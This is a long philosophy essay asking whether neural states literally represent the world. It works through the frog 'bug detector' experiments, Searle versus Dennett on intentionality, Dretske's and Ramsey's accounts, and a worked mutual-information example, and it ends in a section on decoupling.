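# Do living systems represent the world, or only behave as if they do?

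## The question and the words it needs

A mental representation is a state inside an organism that is about something else, usually something outside the organism. A belief that it is raining, for example, is about the weather. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, a technical term that has little to do with doing things on purpose. Biologists and neuroscientists use similar language well beyond human belief, describing neurons as encoding edges, cells as sensing their neighbours, and brains as predicting upcoming sensory input. Philosophers of mind and of neuroscience ask whether such descriptions are literally true of living tissue or only a useful way of talking. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, notes that histories of the modern debate often start with Franz Brentano, who in 1874 proposed "direction toward an object" as the distinguishing mark of the mental.

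Suppose a dark pellet about the size of a fly passes in front of a frog, and the frog lunges and swallows it. One could say that the frog's brain made a mistake, because some state in it was about a fly and was wrong, since there was no fly. One could also describe the episode without mentioning mistakes. Light fell on the retina, nerve fibres fired, and muscles contracted, producing a movement that usually catches flies. Both descriptions fit everything that someone watching the frog could see.

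In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm if it moves like one, but will starve among food that stays still. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while using a magnet to drag small objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres did not react to changes in the general lighting or to the straight edge of a large dark shape, but fired strongly when a small dark object moved into view. These fibres stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, but fired when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. When the experimenters fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibres did not fire. The experimenters were tempted to call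 these fibres "bug perceivers".

The name goes some way beyond what the recordings showed. The moving objects were mostly disks and other shapes on magnets, and the frogs lay stretched on a cork platform, not catching anything. The experiment established that certain fibres respond reliably to certain patterns of contrast and movement. Saying that the response is *about* bugs is a further claim, and it needs its own vocabulary.

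### Vehicle, content and error

The *vehicle* of a representation is the physical state or structure that does the representing, here a burst of firing in some set of nerve cells. The *content* is what the representation is about or conveys, for instance that there is a fly ahead. The philosopher Frances Egan points out in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that whatever a representation causes, it causes through its vehicle. The spikes move the frog's tongue, but the fact that they are about a fly, if it is a fact, does not itself act on any muscle. Martínez observes that researchers also use the word "vehicle" to discuss a candidate representation without committing themselves on which content it carries, or on whether it carries any.

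Egan's illustration is a machine that adds. Put the machine into physical states p1 and p2, and they cause it to go into a third state, p3. One mapping, R, groups the physical states into symbols, such as the numerals "2", "3" and "5". A second mapping, I, assigns numbers to the symbols. The machine adds if, whenever p1 and p2 cause p3,

I(R(p3)) = I(R(p1)) + I(R(p2)).

The mapping R picks out the vehicles, and the mapping I assigns them content. The machine's physics is the same whether or not anyone writes down I, so the second mapping needs its own justification. A frog's nervous system raises the same issue, except that nobody designed it to stand for anything.

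A vehicle with content has an *accuracy condition*: the way the world would have to be for the representation to be accurate. (Some writers say "satisfaction condition", which also covers states such as desires and intentions, which are satisfied if the world comes to match them.) A representation can have an accuracy condition without being accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the truth of a belief that today is sunny depends on both the weather and the belief being about sunshine. A belief that today is hot may be false on the same day.

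*Misrepresentation* happens when a state has a content that the world does not match. An earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example. Out of the corner of your eye, you see crumpled paper blowing along the street, and you see it as a cat. Your brain state is directed at the paper (its target) but has the content *cat*. Because the paper is not a cat, the state misrepresents it.

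The same analysis leaves open whether the frog misrepresents its target, the pellet. If the content of the frog's state is *fly*, the state misrepresents the pellet. If the content is only *small dark moving thing*, the state is accurate, because the pellet is one. If the state has no content, it cannot be right or wrong about anything. The frog fails to get food in all three cases, so a failure of behaviour does not show misrepresentation unless we already know the content.

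### Three questions

Whether a state is a representation at all is a separate question. According to Martínez, cognitive scientists will call activity in the early visual cortex a representation, but not the colour of a neuron or the state of a single ion channel (a pore in the cell membrane). A principled account should explain why. He places the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, and the chemical signalling by which bacteria respond to their own numbers, in a wide grey area between the clear cases. Liberal theorists count many such cases as representations, while stricter ones withhold the term until someone shows that content helps to explain what happens.

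If a state has content, a further question is what determines that content. Place cells in the rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular spot in its surroundings. Many researchers think this firing represents places and, as Martínez remarks, not days of the week. What makes that the right reading? Whether a state represents anything and what it represents can be treated as separate questions, although some philosophers, Nicholas Shea among them, prefer to answer them together. A person might be confident that the frog's brain represents *something* about its prey without knowing how to choose between *fly* and *small dark moving thing*. Another might hold that if nothing settles the choice, it was premature to conclude that the brain represents anything about the prey.

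Even if the firing does represent a fly, we can still ask whether the frog believes that there is a fly in front of it. Beliefs and desires belong to a whole person or animal, and we usually state their content with a "that" clause, as in "she believes that the shop is shut". The representations that neuroscientists describe belong to parts of a nervous system, and the person or animal may have no access to them. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, praises Shea for giving little weight to intuitions about such states, because those intuitions tend to come from thinking about the contents of conscious belief. Conversely, a good theory of what a few cells represent may be of very little help in working out what the animal believes.

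Flexibility is one sign that a system has concepts as well as representations. Many theorists think a system has a concept if it can recombine what it represents. For example, if it can represent that the fly is slow and the heron is fast, it can also represent that the heron is slow and the fly is fast. A state in a frog that only sets off a snap would not show this ability, though it might still be accurate or inaccurate about what is in front of the frog.

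None of these questions is about whether the frog is conscious. A state is conscious, in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) adopts, if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is to feeling dizzy. Intentionality concerns what a state is about. A person in dreamless sleep adjusts the position of their limbs, and so in some sense senses where the limbs are, presumably without feeling anything. Philosophers dispute whether states like the sleeper's have genuine content. Some treat consciousness and intentionality as independent, while others explain one in terms of the other or consider them inseparable. Whether the frog's brain got the pellet wrong is, on the face of it, a question about intentionality alone, so an answer that brings in consciousness needs an argument for doing so.

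### What an answer has to satisfy

Egan lists four demands that philosophers broadly agree a theory of content should meet. The theory should allow for error, assign determinate contents, avoid semantic terms in its explanation, and fit the way scientists attribute content.

It is hard for a theory of representation to leave room for error. The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. (Martínez uses a version of this as a toy theory and adds that no one has ever held it.) Both flies and pellets cause the frog's state, so the state represents *fly or pellet* and is accurate when a pellet causes it. Anything that causes the state becomes part of its content, so the frog can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the resulting contents take the form "A or B or...". The obvious repair, appealing to what *usually* causes the state, doesn't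 settle whether it represents flies or small dark moving things, because both usually cause it, and small dark moving things do so whenever flies do.

Misrepresentation raises the question of determinacy, or which specific content a state has. Egan notes that *fly*, *frog food* and *small dark moving thing* all correlate with the frog's state in its normal surroundings, yet each has a different accuracy condition. A theory that cannot choose among them cannot tell which occasions count as errors, because an error is a case in which the accuracy condition fails. The demands for determinate content and for the possibility of error are therefore hard to meet separately, and a theorist who gives up on determinate content has to say what remains of misrepresentation.

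A theory must also avoid explaining meaning by means of meaning. "The firing represents a fly because the brain interprets it as a sign of a fly" does not help, since the ability to interpret something as a sign also needs explaining. A theory is usually required to give a sufficient condition for having a particular content without using semantic or intentional terms. Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who did most to shape this project, held that if aboutness is real, "it must be something else". The requirement also rules out less obvious moves, such as letting scientists decide what counts as the normal situation for a group of cells and reading the content off from that. Martínez objects that this yields a theory of what the cells' activity represents for the scientists, when the aim was to say what it represents for the animal.

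Some doubt that the project can succeed. A classic argument, which Roderick Chisholm developed in 1957, starts from thoughts about things that do not exist. A physical relation can hold only between things that exist. If the sun shines on a garden, there has to be a sun and a garden. But a child can hope to meet a unicorn although there are none. So, the argument goes, being about something cannot be a physical relation between a state and its object. A common reply is that we build representations of nonexistent things out of representations of things that exist, such as horses and horns. That reply has its own difficulties, and it still leaves the basic representations to be explained.

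The last of the four demands, fit with scientific practice, is the most awkward because the practice varies. In The Transmitter's *What are we talking about?*, sixteen scientists and philosophers describe uses of "representation" that range from a bare correlation between a neural response and a stimulus to a model of the world that a brain can run without input from the thing modelled. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, trace part of the trouble to our learning what representing is from maps, words and diagrams. It is unclear how much of that carries over to neurons, which have no public conventions governing their use.

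In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers using scenarios that described brain activity. Respondents were generally not confident about whether to call the activity a representation, and Favela and Machery concluded that the sciences should reform the concept or drop it. In a commentary on the study, Richmond (2023) accepted the finding but argued that the conclusion rests on an implausible assumption about how scientific concepts work. A working scientist may use a term productively without a rule for every case. *Use and usability* (2026) treats the variety as a reason to doubt that there is a single correct answer to what makes something a representation.

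The fourth demand is still useful. *How Frogs See the World* proposes applying it by asking whether the contents a theory assigns fit the best scientific explanations of what the animal does, instead of whether they sound right. A theory can fail this test even when its assignments are determinate and leave room for error. Scientific practice alone probably cannot settle which theory is right, since an ecologist and a physiologist may both have good explanations of the frog and describe its state differently.

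### The main positions

*Realism* holds that neural representations literally exist. *Neural Representations Observed* claims a strong form of it, that they are as real as neurons and action potentials. *Deflationism*, which Egan defends in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, accepts that the internal vehicles are real but treats the attribution of content to them as a gloss that serves the purposes of whoever makes it. *Fictionalism* holds that neural representations are useful fictions. *Eliminativism* holds that science should stop positing them.

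The boundaries between the positions are not always obvious, and the second, deflationism, is the easiest to misclassify. Egan is a realist about the structures and the causal processes, so Orlandi (2026), reviewing *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents deflationism as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. The differences between the positions are clearest in simple systems, such as frogs and toads, thermostats, bacteria, and neurons growing in a laboratory dish.

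## Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality: Searle and Dennett

The American philosophers John Searle and Daniel Dennett disagreed about when something literally has beliefs and desires. Searle held that some systems really have them, while others only behave as though they do. Dennett held that behaving as though one has beliefs is all there is to having them, provided the behaviour is rich and regular enough.

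### Three ways of being "thirsty"

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks. Someone who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty". Someone looking at a dry garden says that the lawn is thirsty. A French teacher explains that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty".

The first remark is true only if the speaker feels thirst, a state that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this *intrinsic intentionality*. The French phrase is also really about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, but it has no state that is about anything. Searle calls this *as-if intentionality* and insists that it is not a kind of intentionality.

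"Intrinsic" here means only "the real thing". Searle sees nothing mysterious about intrinsic intentionality. In the earlier *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he called it an empirical fact that the brain's causal features produce intentionality in humans and animals.

Searle doesn't object to people saying that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, so long as they don't mean it literally. But scientists sometimes seem to mean such claims literally. Searle quotes a pharmacology article that describes the gut as a "highly intelligent organ" with a developed ability to make decisions, and asks whether anyone really believes that the "gut brain" and the brain do the same sort of thing.

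His argument against anyone who refuses the distinction runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a thing has intentionality whenever someone can describe its behaviour as if it did.
2. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity.
3. Anyone can describe a regular behaviour as if the thing were obeying a rule or pursuing a goal. A dropped stone "wants" to reach the centre of the earth and "follows" the rule s = ½gt² on the way. Water running downhill "looks for" the easiest path and "calculates" the size of the rocks.
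4. So everything has intentionality, stones and water included.
5. That is absurd, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

The argument works against the supposition as stated. It shows that some further fact separates the thirsty person from the lawn, but that fact could be consciousness, the complexity of the behaviour, the internal organisation behind it, or its history. Searle needs a second argument to show that it is consciousness.

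### The connection principle

That second argument starts from the way a thought presents its object, which Searle calls its *aspectual shape*. Someone can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Searle thinks every belief and desire has an aspectual shape.

Searle argues that behaviour cannot settle which aspectual shape a state has, because whatever the man does to get water he also does to get H₂O. Asking him doesn't help, since we would then need to know what he means by "water". Searle says the same about neurons. Even if a perfect brain science let us read the desire for water off a scan, we would be inferring it from a law that connects firing patterns with desires, because the firing, described only as firing, has no aspectual shape.

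A man in dreamless sleep can literally believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado. Yet nothing is going on in his head except neural activity, which on Searle's account has no aspectual shape. Searle answers that when we ascribe the belief to the sleeper, we ascribe to his brain a capacity to produce a conscious thought with the belief's aspectual shape. In the same way, we call a liquid poison because of what it can do, even while it is in the bottle. So every unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness, at least in principle. Searle calls this the *connection principle*. The fatty sheath around a nerve fibre could never become a conscious thought, so it is not a mental state, even though our mental life depends on it.

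The principle challenges many theories of vision and language, which posit rules and inferences that nobody could ever become aware of. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued that the mind contains no such rules. Instead, a neural mechanism produces a pattern of behaviour that is useful to the organism. He likened this change in explanation to Darwin's in biology. A growth hormone turns a plant's leaves to the sun, and plants that turn their leaves tend to survive, but the plant does not turn them in order to survive.

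Unconscious perception is the obvious test of the principle. In a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett, people attended to a voice in one ear while a second voice played in the other. They could report little about the second voice beyond features such as whether it was a man's or a woman's, yet what it said influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences spoken by the first. Searle can easily accommodate this result, because the listeners could have attended to the second voice.

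Blindsight is a harder case for Searle. Some people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess what is there much better than chance. Shifting their attention does not bring the sight back. Searle replies that something is blocking the state from becoming conscious. He argues that it remains accessible in principle, because the same kind of neural state causes conscious experience when nothing interferes.

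Critics have extended the reasoning in this reply. If a state counts as accessible because it is conscious in other people, we can imagine people who are conscious of the rules of grammar that Searle excludes. Compared with them, we would have a blockage. Searle needs a reading of "in principle" that counts the blindsight patient's states as accessible but not the rules of grammar, and it is not clear that he has one.

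The other weak point is Searle's claim about neurons. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, suggests that aspectual shape is just what other theorists call the description under which a state presents its object, and he sees no good reason why such descriptions could not be unconscious. If one creature tracked water by its glint and another by its chemistry, they would make mistakes in different circumstances, even if neither was conscious. Searle would answer that this still leaves open what each is seeking. He imagines an unconscious being that hunts for water and says there is no fact about whether it seeks it as water or as H₂O. This will not convince a reader who thinks a difference in errors is enough for a difference in content.

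### Predicting from the intentional stance

Dennett had already set out his alternative in *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) is the fullest short statement of it, and describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, you work out its physical state and apply the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, you assume it will behave as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. From the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and you predict that it will act to get what it wants, given what it believes.

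Dennett thinks that any system whose behaviour can be predicted "reliably and voluminously" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. He applies the stance to clams, which keep their shells shut until they are "convinced" the danger has passed, and even to lightning.

Dennett had anticipated the objection about stones with the example of a lectern. One could say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, so it does not move, just as a rational agent would not. Dennett answers that this description gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs to match. Searle's stone example fails for the same reason, and Dennett complains in his review that Searle's argument is a version of one that Dennett himself had raised and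 answered a dozen years earlier.

A thermostat is a slightly better candidate for having beliefs than a lectern. We might grant it about half a dozen, for example that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of heat or of boilers, and the same device would control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. At most, we can say it "believes" that something is too high or too low.

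Suppose the thermostat is given an eye that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs it could do without being reorganised. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is workable in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat. He thus treats believing as a matter of degree, whereas Searle thinks a system either has beliefs or does not.

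Dennett argues that belief, on this view, is more than a convenience for observers who know too little physics. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement on Wall Street from the motion of particles. They foresee exactly how a broker's fingers will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares. But if they never use the intentional stance, they miss a regularity that exists whether or not they notice it: countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

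### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say precisely what it means for such a regularity to be there. He takes a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, so that black bars appear. He then adds random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. With a little noise, it takes fewer bits to send "ten black, ten white, repeat" and list the exceptions. As the noise increases, the list grows until this method saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

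Dennett brings the idea closer to minds with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. In principle, one can build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine of this kind would need about 10¹³ cells and fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer could predict its future by applying the rule to trillions of cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead work out White's best move and predict that. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less work.

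For Dennett, beliefs are real in the way that this pattern is. Jerry Fodor also required the pattern to appear in the brain as a structure of sentence-like symbols, but Dennett's "mild realism" does not. Two people may find different patterns in the same noisy data, one simple and rough, the other more complicated and exact, and both patterns may predict well. The drawback of Dennett's view is that if beliefs are patterns of this sort, two different sets of beliefs may fit one person about equally well, with no further fact to determine which set the person has.

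### The vending machine in Panama

Searle could grant all of this and still say that the chess player's intentionality derives from its designers, while ours is original. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland 1987) responds with the example of a "two-bitser", a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state, Q. A good enough slug does too, which counts as a mistake only because the owners want quarters.

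The machine could be shipped to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 were indistinguishable from US quarters to a standard vending machine. If the new owners choose it because it detects quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is an error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

Most people will accept this about a vending machine. Dennett's claim is that it holds for us too. A shopping list on paper is about groceries only derivatively. If you memorise the list instead, he argues, whatever stores it in your brain has exactly the same status as the ink. In place of the machine's owners, we have natural selection, which built our ancestors' brains to do certain jobs. (Teleosemantic theories, which tie content to biological function, work out this thought in detail.)

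In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) agrees with much of Dennett's approach but not with this argument. He points out that natural selection is a fact about our origin, whereas the owners' current wishes are not facts about the machine's origin. He also notes that people ascribed beliefs to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of evolution, and he denies that we need selection to make sense of error. Suppose an animal snaps up flies and, occasionally, a bit of bark blowing past. If it has several other ways of catching flies and passes up every other chance to eat bark, we have reason to say that it was after a fly and made a mistake.

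### Bennett's unity condition

Bennett thinks that Dennett could avoid trouble over thermostats by allowing explanations in terms of beliefs only when they bring together episodes that no single mechanical explanation covers. He calls this requirement the *unity condition*.

A sea creature might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. This one link between stimulus and movement explains everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Another animal might respond to various smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing. No single stimulus or movement is common to all these cases, but in each the animal does something likely to get it food, given what such situations are usually like. The word "usually" allows for cases in which the animal is mistaken.

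By this standard the thermostat, the stone and the running water all fail. The frog may fail too, since a single trigger could explain all the feeding that Lettvin and colleagues described. Bennett would not say that frogs have beliefs until somebody showed that they pursue food in more varied ways.

The condition gives a principled answer to Searle's stone example without mentioning consciousness, but it needs Bennett's addition, a reason to expect the pattern of behaviour to continue. If beliefs explain what an animal does, they should also let us predict what it will do next, and the pattern so far might be an accident. We can expect an animal that has run and climbed for food to dig for it too, either because selection has preserved mechanisms that get its kind fed or because the animal can learn what works. Evolution thus supports the prediction, though it doesn't fix the content of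 the animal's beliefs.

### Blockhead

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that no amount of sensible behaviour is enough to make something intelligent. A typed conversation limited to an hour can go in only finitely many ways. Block supposed that programmers had listed every possible conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When you type a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When you answer, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine, which philosophers later nicknamed "Blockhead", could discuss your holiday plans as well as a friend could, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of processing that produces it.

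Blockhead's list would have far more entries than there are particles in the observable universe, so nobody could build the machine. This is only a limited defence of Dennett, because he claims to say what being a believer *is*, and such an account has to cover merely possible cases. He himself argues from imaginary Martians. He does say that in practice only a system with a complex interior could be so predictable, but Blockhead's interior, though enormous, is not complex in the right way.

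Bennett's position is harder to assess. Blockhead's replies have nothing in common except that they make sense, which looks like the unity Bennett asks for. But we can expect the next reply to make sense only because the programmers chose it, not because of selection or learning. Someone could deny on these grounds that Blockhead understands anything, but the denial would then rest on how the machine got its replies, and no longer on behaviour alone.

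### What each side still has to explain

Searle's difficulties are greatest with simple animals. He is sure that his dog is conscious, because it behaves as conscious creatures do and has eyes, ears and skin much like ours. He has no idea whether fleas, crabs and snails are conscious, and he leaves the question to neurophysiologists. Dennett imagines those neurophysiologists studying a spider. They find separate states that seem to represent the fly's position in the web, the best route to it and the second-best route. On Searle's view, this description can be literally true if the spider is conscious, but is only a metaphor if it is not. Yet the neurophysiologists' model and its predictions would be the same in both cases, so Searle needs to say what the literal version explains that the metaphor does not.

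Searle also cannot say that the spider's state is *for* locating flies, because he denies that organs have functions apart from the value we place on some of their effects. Dennett objects that, on this view, a biologist who thinks eagles' wings are for flying is no closer to the truth than one who thinks they are for displaying feathers.

Dennett has to explain where derivation stops. Ink on a shopping list is about milk because a shopper had thoughts about milk. If those thoughts derive their content from natural selection, they derive it from a process that has no thoughts. Selection must then create content without having any, and the comparison with the shopping list does not show how it could.

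Dennett must also persuade us to give up some firm intuitions. He and Haugeland imagine a man, Jones, transported to a planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses but are a different kind of animal. Jones sees one through a window. Does he mistakenly think it is a horse, or correctly think it is a schmorse? Fodor and Searle expect a definite answer, even if nobody could find it out. Dennett thinks we should settle the question as we would for the vending machine, by looking at what the state is now for. He denies that there is any deeper fact about what Jones really thinks.

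## What an internal state must do to count as a representation

Searle and Dennett disagreed mainly about whole creatures and machines. Neuroscientists attribute content to much smaller things, such as the firing of a few cells, usually because the cells fire when something is present and stay quiet when it is absent. We can ask whether this correlation is enough for a representation, and what else might be needed, without first settling what the whole animal believes.

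### Measuring a correlation

In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon introduced a measure of correlation now known as *mutual information*. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, explains it as a measure of how much an observer can learn about one process by watching another. If X is the state of the world and Y is the state of a detector, then

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

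where the sum runs over every combination of a state x of the world and a state y of the detector. The top of the fraction is the probability that x and y occur together. The bottom is what that probability would be if the two had nothing to do with each other. In that case the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the detector carries no information. The unit is the bit, which is how much you learn when you find out how a fair coin landed.

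Suppose 200 items pass one at a time, in random order, in front of a detector like the frog's. The detector fires for the hundred that are small, dark and moving, and for nothing else. Eighty of those hundred are flies and twenty are pellets.

| | Fly | Pellet | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Detector silent | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first case, "small dark moving thing", only two combinations occur: the detector fires and there is such a thing, or it is silent and there isn't. Each has a probability of 0.5, twice the 0.25 it would have if the detector and the thing were unrelated, so each adds 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits. The total is 1 bit, the most a two-state detector can carry.

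For "fly" there are three combinations:

- It fires and there is a fly: 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.400
- It fires and there is no fly: 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.3) = −0.158
- It is silent and there is no fly: 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.3) = 0.368

The total is about 0.61 bits.

The negative term comes from the twenty occasions when the detector fired at pellets, which would mislead anyone who used the firing as a sign of flies. The term appears only because we chose to ask about flies. It vanishes if we ask about small dark moving things, since a pellet is one, so it doesn't by itself show that the detector made mistakes.

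If a state represents whatever it carries most information about, then of these two candidates the detector represents small dark moving things, and it is never wrong. If a state instead represents everything it carries some information about, then the detector, which carries about 0.11 bits about pellets, represents pellets as well as flies, and firing at a pellet is again no mistake. This is the disjunction problem. Mutual information measures how closely two things go together, but it doesn't determine which candidate the detector is supposed to respond to. It is also symmetrical, so the flies carry exactly as much information about the firing as the firing carries about the flies, yet nobody thinks that flies represent nerve cells.

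### Dretske's repair

The American philosopher Fred Dretske wanted to build content out of information. According to Rupert's *Representation and mental representation* (2018), he began with a stricter notion of information than Shannon's average. A state *indicates* a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. If someone's "cow" state sometimes occurs in front of a horse, it indicates only *cow or horse*. A state cannot indicate falsely in this sense, so Dretske concluded that indicating a condition is not enough to represent it.

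In 1988 he added learning to the account. Suppose that the "cow" state leads someone to fetch a milking stool. This works when there is a cow in the barn but not when there is a horse, and each success strengthens the connection between the state and the action. The state acquires the function of indicating cows because cows are the reason it came to control the fetching of stools. If a horse then triggers the state, it fails to perform that function, and so it misrepresents.

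Facchin reports in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* that Dretske also loosened the definition of indication, so that a state need only make the condition more likely. In the example, firing raises the probability of a fly from 0.4 to 0.8, so it indicates flies. But it also raises the probability of a pellet from 0.1 to 0.2, so it indicates pellets too. Only the history of learning or selection then determines which of the two the state represents.

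That history also lets content help explain behavior, although only the physical state that carries the content moves the muscles. Dretske argued that the state's link with cows explains why it became connected to fetching a stool rather than a saddle.

Theories that tie content to biological function improve on correlation because they allow for error without anyone having to interpret the state. But they do not settle whether a frog's state represents *fly* or *small dark moving thing*, because every fly that fed the frog was both.

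### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey, another American philosopher, argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that this approach assigns a content to a state without first showing that the state functions as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the point with an imaginary kidney specialist who announces that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Asked how, the specialist describes hormones and filtering units. That explains the filtering well, but it doesn't explain why anyone should call it representing.

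Ramsey calls the task of explaining what an internal state must do to count as a representation the *job description challenge*. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws two constraints from his discussion. An answer should somewhat resemble our ordinary idea of a representation, which covers things like maps, memories and hand signals. It also shouldn't count so many things as representations that the term becomes trivial, or set requirements so strict that they exclude useful cases.

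According to Ramsey, receptors fail the challenge because they are merely relay switches in a causal chain. The immune system reliably reacts to infections, but nobody would say its job is to represent them. If a reliable reaction were enough for representation, the claim that thinking involves representations would reduce to the "remarkably boring thesis" that thinking involves states triggered by specific conditions.

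He doesn't think the receptor becomes a representation when Dretske gives it a function. You might plant a tree so that its shadow falls on your chair in the afternoon. You rely on how the shadow depends on the sun, but you use it to keep cool, not to find out where the sun is. If you used the same tree as a sundial, the shadow would be a representation. Facchin uses a gun as an example of the same point. The position of the firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and the pin is there because of that connection, but it does not represent the trigger.

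On this view, the fibres that Lettvin and colleagues nicknamed "bug perceivers" are one link in the causal chain between the fly and the frog's tongue, and describing them that way leaves nothing out.

Morgan replies that Ramsey's conclusion does not follow. Fruit flies use temperature-sensitive neurons to avoid heat, much as someone might use a tree for shade, but the flies may also get information from them about where the heat is. Someone who reads a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella is still learning about the chance of rain. Ramsey has shown that being a receptor is not enough to make something a representation, but some receptors may still be representations because of a further feature.

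Rupert proposes that a detector becomes a *mental* representation if it meets three further conditions. It belongs to a system whose parts together explain intelligent behaviour. It helps to guide that behaviour partly through its connection with the things that the theory of content says it represents. And it came to play this part through distinctively cognitive processes, such as the gradual correction of errors in a network. He takes no position on whether other detectors, such as those in thermostats, are representations of another kind. His conditions exclude the immune system's detectors, provided that we can say which processes are cognitive without relying on the idea of representation. They also leave it unclear whether the frog's fibres qualify, because if the fibres are connected to its tongue from birth, nothing like learning has shaped what they do.

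The philosopher Rosa Cao also thinks that Ramsey dismissed receptors too quickly. In *What are representations for?* (2022), she distinguishes several meanings of "representation". Neuroscientists often mean a pattern of activity that varies along with something of interest, and receptors fit that meaning by definition. Philosophers and psychologists tend to mean whatever plays a certain role, such as carrying information for a user. A receptor must have a user to count as a representation in this sense, and some receptors may have one.

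Ramsey's recent position is fairly close to this, since it also considers what happens to the signal after the detector has fired. According to Sprevak and Fallon, he and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argue that explanations in terms of causal mediators do as well as representational ones in the cases usually offered as evidence for representation. They want the evidence to depend on how later computations use a state.

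### A consumer

A *consumer* is the part of a system that uses a state to guide what the system does. Consumers are central to Ruth Millikan's theory, in which a state's content depends on what its consumer needs in order to do its job. Requiring a consumer rules out many correlations as representations. For example, the level of the sea indicates the position of the moon, but no part of the sea uses that level to guide what the sea does.

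Requiring that a consumer use the state does not rule out enough, because the switch that turns on a boiler uses the bent metal strip in a thermostat. Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, compare such consumers to a typewriter, which takes in keystrokes and acts on them whatever the words mean. They count a consumer as representational only if it responds to whether the information is accurate. It can't compare its information directly with the world, so it has to compare one source of information with another, as you do when you touch fruit that looks real and find that it is wax.

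This leads them to doubt that the frog's bug detectors represent anything, because amphibians do not seem to notice any mismatch between what their eyes and tongues signal after they swallow a dummy. If frogs do notice such mismatches, the kinds they can notice limit what the detectors could represent. For example, if a frog learned to ignore pellets after tasting a few, that would be a reason to think its detectors represent *food* rather than *small dark moving thing*.

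The proposal is attractive because an experiment could bear on it, but it is demanding because it requires that a system be able to discover its own errors. A road map can be wrong even if its owner never finds out, and someone could argue that a frog's brain can likewise misrepresent the world even if the frog can't discover the error. Mamak and Miłkowski would answer that an error that makes no difference to the system exists only for an onlooker. I doubt that the road map settles this, since its content comes from people who could check it.

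### Decoupling

Many theorists look for *decoupling*, the use of a state when its target is absent or not currently causing it. If you can think of a bagel when there is no bagel in the room, your thought is more than a reaction to bagels. Ward points out that writers use the term in several senses. Some mean that an animal can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, which may be a sign that it has representations but doesn't show which of its states they are. Others mean that a particular state can occur without the thing it represents. The philosopher Tyler Burge emphasises perceptual constancy, such as seeing a friend as the same size while she walks away, although her image on your retina shrinks.

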